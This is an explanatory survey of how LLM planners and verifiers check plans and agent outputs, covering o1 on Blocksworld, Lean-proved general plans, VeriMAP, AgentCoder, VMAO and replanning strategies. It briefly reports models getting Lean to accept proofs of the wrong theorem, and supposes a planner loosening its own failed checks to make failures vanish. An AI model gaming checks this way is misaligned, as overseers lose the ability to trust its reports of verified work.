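OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, was the first serious test of the claim that models cannot plan. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of standard Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks, and 52.8% of the Mystery versions. On 110 harder problems with 6 to 20 blocks, it solved about 24%. Given 100 impossible problems, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A validator would reject those 54 plans, but it could not show that no plan exists.

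The researchers then put o1-preview in a loop with a sound verifier for up to ten rounds, stopping earlier when the gains levelled off or the cost grew too high.

| Test set | One attempt | In the loop | Rounds | Cost: one attempt / loop | Ceiling for fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, hard (110) | 24% | 98% | 7 | $52 / $139 | 85% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (55) | 13% | 44% | 7 | $43 / $203 | 61% |
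| Graph colouring, hard (50) | 64% | 94% | 10 | $27 / $56 | 100% |
| Travel planning (180) | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68 / $432 | 65% |
| Trip planning, 10 cities (200) | 4% | 16% | 4 | $131 / $535 | 15% |

The last column, a rough calculation from the other figures, helps separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. It gives the share that a sound verifier would accept if o1 made the same number of independent attempts and every problem were equally hard. Real problems vary in difficulty, so independent attempts would probably do worse than this.

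On hard Blocksworld, the loop exceeded the ceiling, so the verifier's feedback probably helped o1 find better plans. On the two travel tests, the loop roughly matched the ceiling, so feedback may have helped there too. On Sokoban and graph colouring, extra attempts could explain the whole gain.

The smaller o1-mini gained much less on most of the tests, rising from 1% to 10% on hard Blocksworld and from 11% to 13% on Sokoban. Its largest gains were on graph colouring (50% to 84%) and travel planning (2% to 41%).

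For problems already in PDDL, Fast Downward, a planning program, was a more sensible choice than either model. It solved all the standard Blocksworld problems in about 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds each and missed some.

### How well do newer models plan?

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, make the strongest case against the claim that models cannot plan. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than a thousand steps. The models had no tools or feedback, and the plan validator VAL only scored their final plans.

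| | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, an older planning program | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planning programs, and random names reduced its total by only 14. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so memory may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total. It also wrote more reasoning when the names were random. The argument from constant time per token is therefore weak for models that can write more on harder problems.

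This result weakens Kambhampati and colleagues' claim about ability, but not their argument for guarantees. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and without a validator a user could not reliably tell a valid plan of several hundred steps from an invalid one. The model solved all 45 problems in a domain about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, but only 16 of 45 in one about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34.

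Extra rules make planning harder. Mantenoglou and colleagues added rules such as "the green door must stay locked" to existing problems. In one example, three rules lengthen the shortest valid plan from 4 actions to 14. When asked for the shortest plan, models including GPT-5 did worse as the number of rules grew.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared newer models with and without formal tools. In its pipeline, a model turns a request into PDDL, agents repair the PDDL using reports from a validator, and a planning program finds the plan. The table gives success rates on PlanBench, a planning benchmark.

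| Domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with tools | Gemini-3-flash alone | Gemini-3-flash with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7% | 100% | 98% | 97% |

The tools greatly improved GPT-5.4's results but made no real difference to Gemini's. GPT-5.4's low scores without tools may not reflect its ability. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on these domains without tools, against 28% for GPT-5.4, which suggests that the settings or the grading played a part. GPT-5-mini also graded each plan by comparing it with a reference answer, a method that La Malfa and colleagues warn is brittle. Since the pipeline includes a planning program as well as a validator, the gains show the value of the whole set of tools rather than the validator alone.

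On three scheduling tasks, the tools changed GPT-5.4's results by no more than four points in either direction. The evidence so far suggests that a verifier raises accuracy most when the model often fails but can still produce a valid answer within a few attempts. When a model already succeeds 97% of the time, a verifier is mainly useful for identifying the 3% of attempts that fail.

### Translating a request for a solver

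Most users write requests in ordinary language, which must be translated before a formal tool can use them. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to do this. The model turns a travel request into a list of steps in English, then turns each step into code that states a constraint. A solver called Z3 looks for values, such as dates, flights and hotels, that satisfy all the constraints. With enough time, it either finds such values or proves that none exist.

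The tests used TravelPlanner, a benchmark of requests for trips within the United States that must meet budgets and other conditions. On its 1,000 test requests, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 4.4% of the time when planning directly. With the solver, GPT-4 succeeded 90.2% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 93.9%. On the 180 validation requests, both models reached 93.3% with the solver, compared with 65% for o1-preview in the LLM-Modulo loop. The prompts contained worked examples written for this benchmark, so a new kind of request might need some preparation. When GPT-4o used the method on four other types of problem, with little new instruction, it found the best solution in 72% to 100% of cases.

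The solver's answer always satisfies the constraints the model writes, but those constraints may be wrong. For example, a five-day trip that visits two cities needs three journeys. The model's code has to place the first journey on the first day, the third on the last day, and the second between them. If the code leaves out the condition on the second journey, the solver could schedule that journey after the traveller gets home and still accept the plan as valid.

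With Mistral Large, a weaker model, the system delivered plans for 130 of the 180 validation requests, and ten of those plans broke the benchmark's rules. With Claude 3 Opus, about 15 of the 954 plans delivered on the test set broke them. The solver had approved all of these plans, so the errors most likely came from the translation. A translation error can also prevent the system from delivering any plan, for example when the code crashes or the model adds a condition that the user never set.

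Simple changes to the translation had large effects on the pass rate. When the models put the details of the request into fixed fields before translating it, the pass rate on the validation set rose from 93.3% to over 98% for both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and from 66.7% to 84.4% for Mistral Large. When Hao and colleagues reworded the prompts, GPT-4's rate fell from 93.3% to 86.7%.

A solver can also help with impossible requests by identifying which constraints conflict. The model uses this information to suggest a change, such as a larger budget or a different city. In tests with simulated users, this led to a workable plan for 79% of impossible international requests within ten rounds, compared with 25% without the solver, though that version had only one round.

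### Proving that a plan works in every case

A validator checks one plan for one problem. Stein and colleagues instead check a general plan, which is a program that takes any problem in a domain and writes a plan for it. For Blocksworld, such a program could put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. Even if it solved a thousand test problems, it could still fail on another, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol prove that it always works.

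The method uses Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. A program that uses no language model first translates the domain's rules into Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol then writes the general plan, starting from a strategy that the researchers have already checked. The system runs the general plan on six small problems, validates the results with VAL and returns any errors to the model. Finally, the model writes a proof that, for every valid starting state and goal, all the actions in the resulting plan are legal and the last state satisfies the goal. Lean checks the proof and reports any errors, and the model revises it.

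This worked in 12 of 13 domains. In seven, the model wrote the whole proof at once and needed at most three revisions. In the other six, it responded that a complete proof was too complex to write at once, so the researchers had it write an outline and prove the parts separately. That worked in five of the six. The exception was Transport, where the general plan solved every easy and medium test problem, but the model could not prove that the plan would always work. The successful runs took between 9 and 54 minutes.

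Models sometimes get Lean to accept code that does not prove the intended result, so the system also confirms that the theorem is unchanged, rejects extra assumptions and rechecks the finished proof from scratch.

The guarantee applies only to problems that meet the conditions the user supplies. In the spanner domain, the plan is to pick up every spanner on the way to the nuts and use a new one for each nut. The conditions are that the path has no loops and that there are at least as many spanners as nuts, so the proof does not cover a problem with too few spanners. The method suits stable domains where the same kind of problem recurs, because one proof can replace many separate checks.

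### A trained verifier for plan graphs

Most plans that agents make for each other have no formal specification. Suppose a plan should send a poster to one image tool and a chart to another, but swaps them. Each step seems plausible and both tools accept images, so neither a language model reading the steps nor a check of file types is likely to catch the mistake. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to argue for a verifier that checks how the steps connect.

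GNNVerifier works on a dependency graph like the one in the briefing example, where each node is a step and its chosen tool. For each node, it measures how well the tool fits the step's description, compared with similar tools. For each arrow, it measures whether the first tool's output fits the second tool's input and how often the two tools appear together in known plans. It also checks whether other tools usually come between the two, which could mean the plan has skipped a step.

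A graph neural network, a model that passes information along the arrows, combines these measurements with the user's request. It gives three kinds of score between 0 and 1: how plausible the whole plan is, how likely each node is to have the wrong tool, and how likely each arrow is to be unreliable. The researchers trained it on correct plans that they had damaged by replacing tools with similar ones, deleting steps or merging several steps into one. The damaged plans still had compatible inputs and outputs, so the network had to learn to detect errors other than mismatched types.

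The scores also guide the correction. If the plan's overall score is below a threshold, the system marks the riskiest nodes and arrows and lists up to three suitable tools for each. A language model can then make at most three changes, replacing a tool at a marked node or inserting a step on a marked arrow. The system keeps the new plan only if its overall score is higher.

The main tests used GPT-4o and 500 requests from each of four test sets. Accuracy is the share of plans whose tools and connections all match a reference plan. These are the results when GPT-4o wrote the whole plan at once:

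| Test set | Original plan | Model revises its own plan | Rule-based check of connections | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 34.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| Multimedia | 49.6% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| DailyLife | 72.8% | 48.2% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| UltraTool | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.4% | 42.8% |

GNNVerifier improved accuracy by 6 to 10 points, while revision without a verifier lowered it every time. The rule-based check, which tests whether connected tools are compatible, did almost as well on UltraTool but added little elsewhere. When the researchers replaced the graph network with one that ignored the connections between steps, accuracy on HuggingFace fell to 33.0%, slightly below that of the original plans.

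The tests did not run the plans, so these figures measure only plan quality. A different plan counts as wrong even if it would have worked, so the accuracy figures may be too low. Some of the gains may also come from plans becoming more like the known plans the verifier learned from.

GNNVerifier is external because its scores come from a separate trained network instead of a language model. It is not sound, because it estimates plausibility from examples and can give a high score to a plan that will fail, especially if the error is unlike those in its training data. On UltraTool, 57% of the final plans still differed from the reference.

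## How does a planner write checks for another agent's output?

When no formal specification exists, someone has to write down what an acceptable output would be. In VeriMAP (Xu et al.), the planner does this while it divides up the task, before any executor starts work. The planner has no access to the tests that score the final answer.

### What the planner writes for each subtask

Each subtask is a node in the dependency graph. Xu and colleagues prompted the planner to give each node an identifier, a short name, an instruction, a list of inputs, a list of outputs and a list of checks.

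The instruction has to explain the goal, how to use the inputs and, briefly, why the step matters. Another agent should be able to follow it without understanding the overall task. The planner should leave the method to the executor unless a particular algorithm is essential.

Later steps refer to each input and output by a fixed name. These names help the next executor find its material, and they make the checks possible because code must locate a value to test it.

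A Python check contains an assertion, a condition that must be true or the program stops with an error. The planner is prompted to write tests for structure (the output exists and has the right format), function (the result is correct) and edge cases such as empty lists or negative numbers. Each piece of code should contain only one assertion, so that a failure points to one fault. The planner writes natural-language checks, which are instructions to a judging model, for requirements that code cannot easily test.

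In the briefing example, the node for stating each section's key claim might look like this in VeriMAP's format:

```json
{
  "id": "S2",
  "name": "State key claims",
  "instruction": "For each section, write one sentence stating its key claim. Keep the sections in order and use at most 250 words in total. A later step will build a short briefing from these sentences.",
  "input": ["S1.sections"],
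  "output": ["claims"],
  "verification": [
    {
      "name": "test_claims_one_per_section",
      "type": "python",
      "code": "assert len(outputs['claims']) == len(inputs['sections'])"
    },
    {
      "name": "test_claims_total_length",
      "type": "python",
      "code": "assert sum(len(c.split()) for c in outputs['claims']) <= 250"
    },
    {
      "name": "test_claims_are_main_claims",
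      "type": "llm",
      "content": "Compare each sentence with its section. Fail the output if any sentence only names a topic or states a minor point."
    }
  ]
}
```

The first check compares the number of claims with the number of sections, so it would reject a list that summarised every paragraph. The second checks the word count against a limit that can't be inferred from the sections, because it comes from the user's request for a one-page briefing, which also needs room for the figures. The third check needs a reader, because no simple program can tell a section's main claim from a minor one.

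The prompt also tells the planner to choose subtasks whose outputs can be checked, which can change the plan. For example, "Understand the report" is hard to test, so the planner might instead ask for a list with one claim per section, which is much easier to test.

### What the executor sees

An executor receives the subtask's name, instruction and inputs, and a description of the expected outputs, but usually not the user's overall task. Because this job is smaller, a cheaper model can do it. In their main tests, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini as the executor.

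The separation is partial, because the planner can list the user's original request among a node's inputs. The executor's prompt also includes an instruction to anticipate what later agents will need, which is difficult without seeing the plan.

The published executor prompt does not include the checks, so an executor learns of a requirement either from its instruction or by failing a check. Not seeing the checks makes it harder for the executor to produce something that merely passes them, but it may fail an attempt because a requirement appears only in a check. Other designs share the criteria in advance. In one of Anthropic's systems, agents agree on "sprint contracts" before starting work.

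### How the verifier reaches a verdict

VeriMAP's verifier runs the Python checks in an interpreter. For each natural-language check, it gives a judging model the input, the criterion and the output. The model must return 1 for success or 0 for failure, with a short explanation of how to correct the output. The judging model has the same tools as the executor, and its prompt requires it to use them to test claims independently.

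One failed check fails the whole subtask, and the coordinator then starts a retry with the error message or explanation as feedback. This strict rule makes it harder for a bad output to pass, but every added check is another chance to reject a good one. Suppose that each of three checks accepts 95% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, and that their errors are independent. All three accept

0.95³ ≈ 86% of right outputs and 0.5³ = 12.5% of wrong ones.

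With a single check of this kind, the odds that an accepted output is right are 1.9 times as high, and with all three they are about 6.9 times as high. Real checks written by one planner will often miss the same errors, so the gain would usually be smaller. Xu and colleagues suggest that later systems could give some checks more weight than others.

The mix of checks depends on the kind of task. These are the average numbers of checks that VeriMAP ran per task:

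| Test set | Python checks | Natural-language checks |
|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions that combine several news articles) | 0.25 | 7.36 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 8.71 | 1.75 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder, more realistic programming) | 14.15 | 2.41 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 6.39 | 1.46 |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 10.96 | 5.07 |

For questions about news articles, nearly all the checks depend on a language model's judgment. The judge and the executor are both GPT-4o-mini, so the judge may be lenient towards the executor's mistakes. Even if the planner gives the judge better questions to answer, its ability to judge stays the same.

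### A worked example from a mathematics olympiad

One of the olympiad problems in Xu and colleagues' tests gives the equation

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

and asks whether some real number x₀ is never a solution, whatever real value a takes.

Collecting the terms that contain a gives

a(x⁴ − 3x² − 4) + x⁴ + x³ − 2x² = 0.

If the expression in brackets is not zero, dividing by it gives a value of a that makes x a solution:

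a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4).

So x₀ must be a number that makes the denominator zero. The denominator factors into (x − 2)(x + 2)(x² + 1), so its only real zeros are x = 2 and x = −2. The formula doesn't apply at these two values, so we have to go back to the equation to check them.

| x | Coefficient of a | Remaining terms | The equation becomes | Values of a that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
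| 2 | 0 | 16 + 8 − 8 = 16 | 16 = 0 | None |
| −2 | 0 | 16 − 8 − 8 = 0 | 0 = 0 | All |
| 1 (for comparison) | −6 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | −6a = 0 | a = 0 |

At x = −2, the remaining terms are also zero, so −2 is always a solution, which is the opposite of what the question asks for. The answer is only 2.

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a version that used a generic verifier. Both planners set three steps: solve for a, find where the denominator is zero, and check the results and state the final answer. In both systems, the second step correctly returned −2 and 2, and the executor for the third step then gave those numbers as the final answer.

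The generic verifier accepted this answer because both numbers make the denominator zero. It used only the second step's result and never tested the numbers against the full equation.

VeriMAP's planner wrote a Python check for the third step that substitutes each proposed number into the original equation and simplifies. The check rejects the number if *a* remains, because some value of *a* would then make the number a solution, or if the result is zero, because the number is then a solution for every value of *a*. Substituting 2 leaves 16, which passes, but substituting −2 leaves 0, so the check failed with a message that −2 is always a solution. The executor tried again with this feedback and answered 2.

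Xu and colleagues credit the test for whether a is still present with catching the error. But a cancels out at x = −2, so the test for zero must have caught it. The test for a would reject a value such as x = 1, which leaves −6a.

The planner could write this check without knowing the answer because it only needed to know what any right answer must satisfy. But the check tests only the numbers it receives, so it would accept an empty list. An executor that wrongly found no such number could therefore pass unless another check required at least one.

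The two systems differed in their plans as well as their checks. VeriMAP's plan had an extra arrow from the first step to the third, which gave the third step the formula for a and may have contributed to the correction. Xu and colleagues take the extra arrow as a sign that having to write checks leads a planner to make better plans. That is plausible, but one chosen example cannot establish it.

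### Why the planner is well placed to write checks

The main argument for this design is that the planner has information about what later steps require and can turn those requirements into conditions on a single output. A verifier can then check the output against those conditions without understanding the whole task. Xu and colleagues compare this to good project management, in which people receive assignments with clear acceptance criteria.

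In the briefing example, the planner turns the user's one-page limit into a 250-word limit on one list. An executor or verifier given only the instruction "state each section's key claim" could not derive that number. If the planner also writes the limit into the instruction, as in the node above, a generic verifier can read it there. The planner's check then adds less information, but it still guarantees that a program counts the words.

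The argument depends on being able to divide the overall requirement into local ones. If C₁ to Cₙ are the conditions that the checks test and G is what the user wants, the checks are sufficient only if

C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ together imply G.

VeriMAP has no separate step that tests this implication. In the briefing example, each list could pass its own checks while a claim and a figure contradict each other. A check on the final briefing could look for contradictions, but only if the planner wrote one.

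*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), which studies agents that share data, points out another gap in VeriMAP's checks, which test outputs but not whether the agents are working from consistent information. An agent might use a price that another agent has since updated, and its output could still pass every check. This risk is lower in VeriMAP than in systems where agents work in parallel, because VeriMAP runs its subtasks one at a time.

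### What if the planner misreads the task?

A planner that misunderstands the task can write the same mistake into both the instruction and the check, so that the executor does the wrong thing and the verifier passes the result.

In the olympiad problem, for example, the planner could have taken the question to mean "for which x is the formula for a undefined?" and written a check that the denominator is zero. That check would have passed −2 every time. If it had also required both numbers, it would have rejected the right answer.

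Xu and colleagues accept much of this objection, acknowledging that weaker planners may write worse checks and that poorly specified checks could reinforce flawed reasoning. The planning flaws they saw in their experiments included altered boundary conditions, wrong default values and missing processing steps. A planner that makes one of these mistakes in an instruction could easily repeat it in the check.

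Where possible, a planner should test outputs against material from the user, because such checks are less exposed to the problem. The check that caught −2 used the equation in the user's question. A check on the denominator would have relied on the planner's view that a zero denominator is enough to decide the answer.

Another partial remedy is to review the plan before anyone carries it out. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) includes a verifier that receives the user's task, the list of tools and the plan, so it could notice if the planner has misread the task. But its instructions are to approve any plan that could plausibly be carried out, and to ask for changes only to fix a concrete defect that a different plan would avoid. They also include not objecting to a lack of exhaustive verification, so the verifier is a weak safeguard against missing checks.

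Having a different model write the checks does not fully solve the problem either. *As You Wish* (2026), a system that plans missions in agriculture, has one model write the mission and another translate the user's request into a logical formula. A program called SPIN then tests the mission against the formula. The paper acknowledges that the formula is not guaranteed to match the request, so a person or a language model first reviews example runs. The two models must also agree on how many tasks the mission contains. They share nothing else at this stage, because discussing the mission could lead one to adopt the other's mistakes. Comparing the number of tasks is a quick test that would catch a forgotten task but would not show whether a model had misunderstood one.

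### Tests by an agent that has not seen the code

Code generation systems have used a separate agent to write tests since 2023. *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides the work between a programmer agent, a test designer agent and a script that runs the tests. The test designer reads the same task description as the programmer but never sees the code. It writes basic tests, edge cases and tests with large inputs. If the code fails, the programmer receives the error messages and revises the code, for up to five rounds in the paper's experiments.

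The researchers tested whether the separation mattered by having one agent write the code and then the tests in the same conversation. This table compares the two arrangements, using GPT-3.5-turbo. A test counts as correct if the benchmark's reference solution passes it, and coverage is the share of that solution's lines that the tests run.

| | HumanEval, one agent | HumanEval, separate agents | MBPP, one agent | MBPP, separate agents |
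|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 61.0% | 87.8% | 51.8% | 89.9% |
| Line coverage | 72.5% | 87.5% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Problems solved | 71.3% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 89.9% |

Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Writing both the code and the tests may distract the agent, and tests written after the code may miss the same cases the code does. For example, an agent whose code ignores empty lists may not think to test them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

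Running the tests also mattered. On HumanEval, the programmer alone solved 61.0% of problems. It solved 64.0% when it received the designed tests but had to work out for itself whether the code would pass, and 79.9% when the tests were run.

VeriMAP's planner has the same protection against the executor's oversights, because it writes its checks before it sees any output. But it also writes the executor's instruction, so a misunderstanding can affect both the instruction and the checks. In AgentCoder, the programmer and test designer each read the original description, so if one of them misreads it, the code may fail a test. The system treats such failures as errors in the code and has the programmer revise it. About one in eight of the HumanEval tests was wrong even though a separate agent wrote them, so some of these revisions would have been attempts to satisfy a faulty test.

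### A verifier that does not know the plan

*BMW Agents* (Crawford, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for automating industrial tasks that deliberately limits what its verifier sees. The verifier receives the user's instruction and the final result, and returns true or false. It does not see the plan or any intermediate results, which Crawford and colleagues say prevents bias. If the result is unsatisfactory, the system makes a new plan.

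This verifier cannot inherit a misreading from the plan. Given the olympiad question and the answer "−2 and 2", it would not see the reasoning about denominators, so it might go back to the equation. However, it can act only after all the work is finished, and a verdict of "false" does not show which step went wrong. It also has to work out for itself what a good result would be, so it still depends on one model's reading of the request.

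A system could use both kinds of check, with planner-written ones between steps and an independent one at the end. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, uses an arrangement between the two. The planner and the verifier both receive the full specification, while the executor gets only a brief summary and the planner's messages. The verifier must confirm every requirement for itself. This works best when a detailed specification exists, because the verifier can then compare the work with something more definite than a short request.

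In *StructAgent* (2026), a system for long tasks on a computer, a module separate from both the planner and the final verifier writes the criteria. When a task begins, this module reads the user's instruction and a screenshot and lists the outcomes that the task requires. A verifier later judges each outcome separately, including when the planner declares the task finished. The planner therefore cannot declare success just by completing its own plan, although the separate module could also misread the instruction.

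### Checks written when the system is built

Developers can also write one set of criteria and apply it to every task. The verifier in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) checks the same four things after every step: whether the result meets the step's objective, whether the tool received suitable inputs, whether it ran without errors, and whether the step respected rules such as access permissions. Nobody has to write new checks for each task, so the planner can't leave out any of the four. But because the criteria are general, a model has to work out what each one means for each step.

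*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) has a planner write criteria for a kind of task instead of a single task. The user describes the kind of task, such as completing Python functions, and the planner designs a team of agents for it. Each agent has a contract that lists its inputs, its outputs, and the behaviour it must show or avoid. In the Python team, for example, the agent that analyses the request must list every edge case mentioned in the request and must not write code.

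The system then generates each agent and tests it before putting it to work. It first checks that the agent's code is well formed and can start. Next, a verifier model simulates the agent on sample inputs and compares its behaviour with the contract. Depending on the type of failure, the system can regenerate the agent, search for missing outside information or revise the plan. Once the team is running, a verifier also checks each output against the agent's criteria before passing it on.

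In one published example, a team for competition mathematics needed an agent to classify problems without solving them, but the generated agent had instructions to solve them. The verifier rejected it three times in eight minutes. The first and third rejections identified this conflict, while the second raised only technical faults in the definition of a search tool. Xu and Tai present the repeated rejections as evidence that the verifier can detect an agent with the wrong role. The rejections also show that detecting the fault was not enough to get it fixed, and that the verifier's feedback was inconsistent.

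On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, the full system scored 82.7. Removing verification lowered the score to 75.6, the largest drop from removing any one component. Removing planning lowered it to 79.2. Each score comes from a single run with GPT-4o-mini. Xu and Tai describe the experiment as removing parts of the construction phase, so it is better evidence for testing agents before they run than for checking their outputs afterwards.

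Criteria written for a type of task, before the specific problem is known, cannot include that problem's details. For example, Meta-Agent's mathematics team has a rule that an answer must fail if it does not satisfy the problem's conditions when substituted back. Substitution also caught −2 in the olympiad example, but there VeriMAP's planner had the equation and could write the check as code. In Meta-Agent, a language model has to apply the rule to each new problem.

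## What happens when a check fails?

When an output fails its check, a coordinator can run the subtask again, get a new plan from the planner, or give up. VeriMAP tries these in that order.

### VeriMAP's coordinator

Xu and colleagues publish the procedure as pseudocode, which comes to this:

1. Sort the subtasks so that each one comes after those it depends on.
2. Take the next subtask and collect the outputs it needs.
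3. Run the executor, then all of the subtask's checks.
4. If every check passes, go to the next subtask. After the last one, return the output of the subtask that the planner marked as final.
5. If a check fails, run the executor again with its previous output and the feedback from the check. A subtask gets three attempts in all.
6. After a third failure, send the planner the failed plan, along with the inputs and outputs of the failed subtask and of its two previous generations in the graph.
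7. Start again from step 1 with the new plan. After five plans, stop and report failure.

Suppose the briefing from the earlier example fails three times because a claim contradicts a figure. The planner then receives the failed briefing, the two lists that fed it, and the sections behind those lists, which in this case is the whole plan. In a longer plan, if the error began three or more steps before the briefing, the planner would not receive the work where it began.

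A plan with four subtasks could take up to 12 attempts, and five such plans could take 60. The coordinator usually stops much earlier. It used an average of 1.17 plans per problem on grade-school mathematics and 1.85 on the harder programming tasks.

One line of the pseudocode would need correcting before anyone reused it. After writing a new plan, the coordinator returns to line 1, and line 2 then resets the count of plans to zero. As written, the loop would never reach its limit of five. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes the limit clearly.

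### Keeping what worked

*Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes VMAO, a market research system built at Amazon Web Services and the bank HSBC. Its planner splits a query into sub-questions and writes criteria for a complete answer to each. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answer the sub-questions, up to three at a time.

VeriMAP checks each output before the next subtask starts, while VMAO checks after all the sub-questions have run. VMAO's verifier, Claude Opus 4.5, gives each answer a completeness score from 0 to 1, lists gaps and contradictions, and recommends accepting, retrying or escalating it. A replanner can then retry weak answers, add sub-questions, or merge the results of several attempts. Retries add to earlier findings instead of replacing them.

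In one published example, the query is why service quality declined and how this affected profit:

| Sub-question | Score, round 1 | Action | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service metrics | 0.90 | Keep | 0.90 |
| Customer feedback | 0.45 | Retry | 0.45 |
| Profit data | 0.85 | Keep | 0.85 |
| Comparison with competitors | 0.30 | Retry | 0.75 |
| Root cause | 0.25 | Retry | 0.80 |
| External factors | – | Add | 0.80 |
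| Correlation analysis | – | Add | 0.85 |
| **Complete** | **2 of 5 (40%)** | | **6 of 7 (86%)** |

The system then wrote its final answer, although the retry had not improved the customer feedback. Without the two new sub-questions, four of five would have been complete, or 80%. Every sub-question counts equally toward the share completed, so adding easy ones can raise it while a serious gap remains.

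VMAO ends the loop when it meets any of five conditions:

- At least 80% of sub-questions are complete.
- Confidence is at least 75% and half of the sub-questions are complete.
- The last round improved the results by less than 5%.
- The run has used a million tokens.
- The run has gone through three rounds.

More than 75% of the test queries ended on one of the last three conditions, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to cautious thresholds. VeriMAP reports a failure when it runs out of plans, but VMAO writes an answer whichever condition ends the loop, so a finished answer from VMAO is weak evidence that the work passed verification.

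Checking late also lets weak answers affect later ones. A sub-question that depends on an earlier answer runs before the verifier has scored that answer. This may be part of the reason the root-cause analysis scored only 0.25 in the first round.

### Retry or new plan?

A retry makes sense when another attempt might avoid the mistake, as with a failed search or an arithmetic error. It is unlikely to help when the instruction is ambiguous or when a wrong input has already passed its own check. If the check is wrong, a retry can make things worse, because the executor may change a correct output until it passes.

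A new plan can fix all of these problems, but it may also replace a good plan because an executor failed by chance. If the planner also writes the checks, it writes new ones with each plan, so it can make a failure go away by writing a looser check. VeriMAP's replanning prompt includes an instruction to address the previous issues, but no requirement to keep the check that failed. A coordinator could carry that check over to the new plan unless there was reason to think the check was wrong.

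In VMAO, most replanning actions were retries. Zhang and colleagues conclude that failed tools and poor search results cause more gaps than bad planning does. However, the replanner chose these actions itself, so the count reflects a model's judgment of what was needed, not necessarily what caused the gaps.

*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes a system from the software company SAP that makes the choice in stages. A fast model reads each output and decides whether to continue, retry with a revised message, or interrupt the plan. After an interruption, a replanner decides whether the plan needs to change and whether it needs different agents. If the current agents are enough, it edits the plan and keeps the finished subtasks. Otherwise, it searches the list of available agents again and writes a full new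 plan.

Dhanyamraju and colleagues tested recovery with simulated agents that gave incomplete or ambiguous responses. The system's answers contained 94% of the expected content when it had fewer than ten agents to choose from, but only 32% when it had 200. A ReAct agent, which decides one step at a time, reached 59% with 200. The researchers suggest that errors build up as the system repeatedly searches a long list of agents. That is plausible, but the small and large tests used different scenarios, and the two systems differ in many other ways.

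### Restart or keep finished work?

*Dittany* (2026), a framework for repairing partly failed runs, gives the example of a travel-planning team in which one agent picks three cities, another returns a list of hotels and transport that breaks off partway, and a third cannot finish the itinerary. The choice of cities may still be good, so restarting the whole run would waste it. A restart could also replace correct outputs with wrong ones. But keeping finished work can preserve the error that caused the failure, if that error passed its check.

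Repairing only the failed part of a plan can take much less computation than replanning all of it. *SAGE* (2026) describes a planner that rewrites only the remaining steps of the failed sub-goal. It recovered from deliberately introduced failures as often as whole-plan replanning did, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer model calls. It relied on a hand-written verifier that uses no language model, so the reduction may be smaller where nobody can write one.

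*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared rerunning a failed task from the start with correcting it partway through, using 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems, mostly on web tasks. Rerunning the whole task up to three times repaired at most 37 failures (7%), even when the agents received feedback on the failed answer. The paper's correction method replays the recorded steps up to the suspected fault, gives the system a correction there, and lets it continue. A single correction repaired 108 failures (20%).

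This method both keeps the earlier work and points to a specific fault, so the gap between the two figures does not show which matters more. The models also ran at temperature 0, which keeps random variation low, and reruns might do better with more variation. Even with the better method, four in five failures remained.

HTN-Orchestrate, from Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HTN-Orchestrate*, takes a middle course by discarding the plan but keeping the evidence. Its planner builds a tree of subtasks, and a separate agent manages the workers on each subtask that needs no further division. When the tree cannot produce an answer, the system rebuilds it as follows:

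1. It stops any remaining work and extracts facts from the finished and partial reports. Each fact must come with a word-for-word quotation and its source.
2. It adds the questions that are still open and the reason the old approach stalled.
3. The planner uses this material to build a new tree for the original task. No new subtask starts out marked as done.

Under the last rule, old evidence can guide the new plan but can't replace any of the plan's work. The quotations make unsupported claims less likely to remain, though a source can be wrong.

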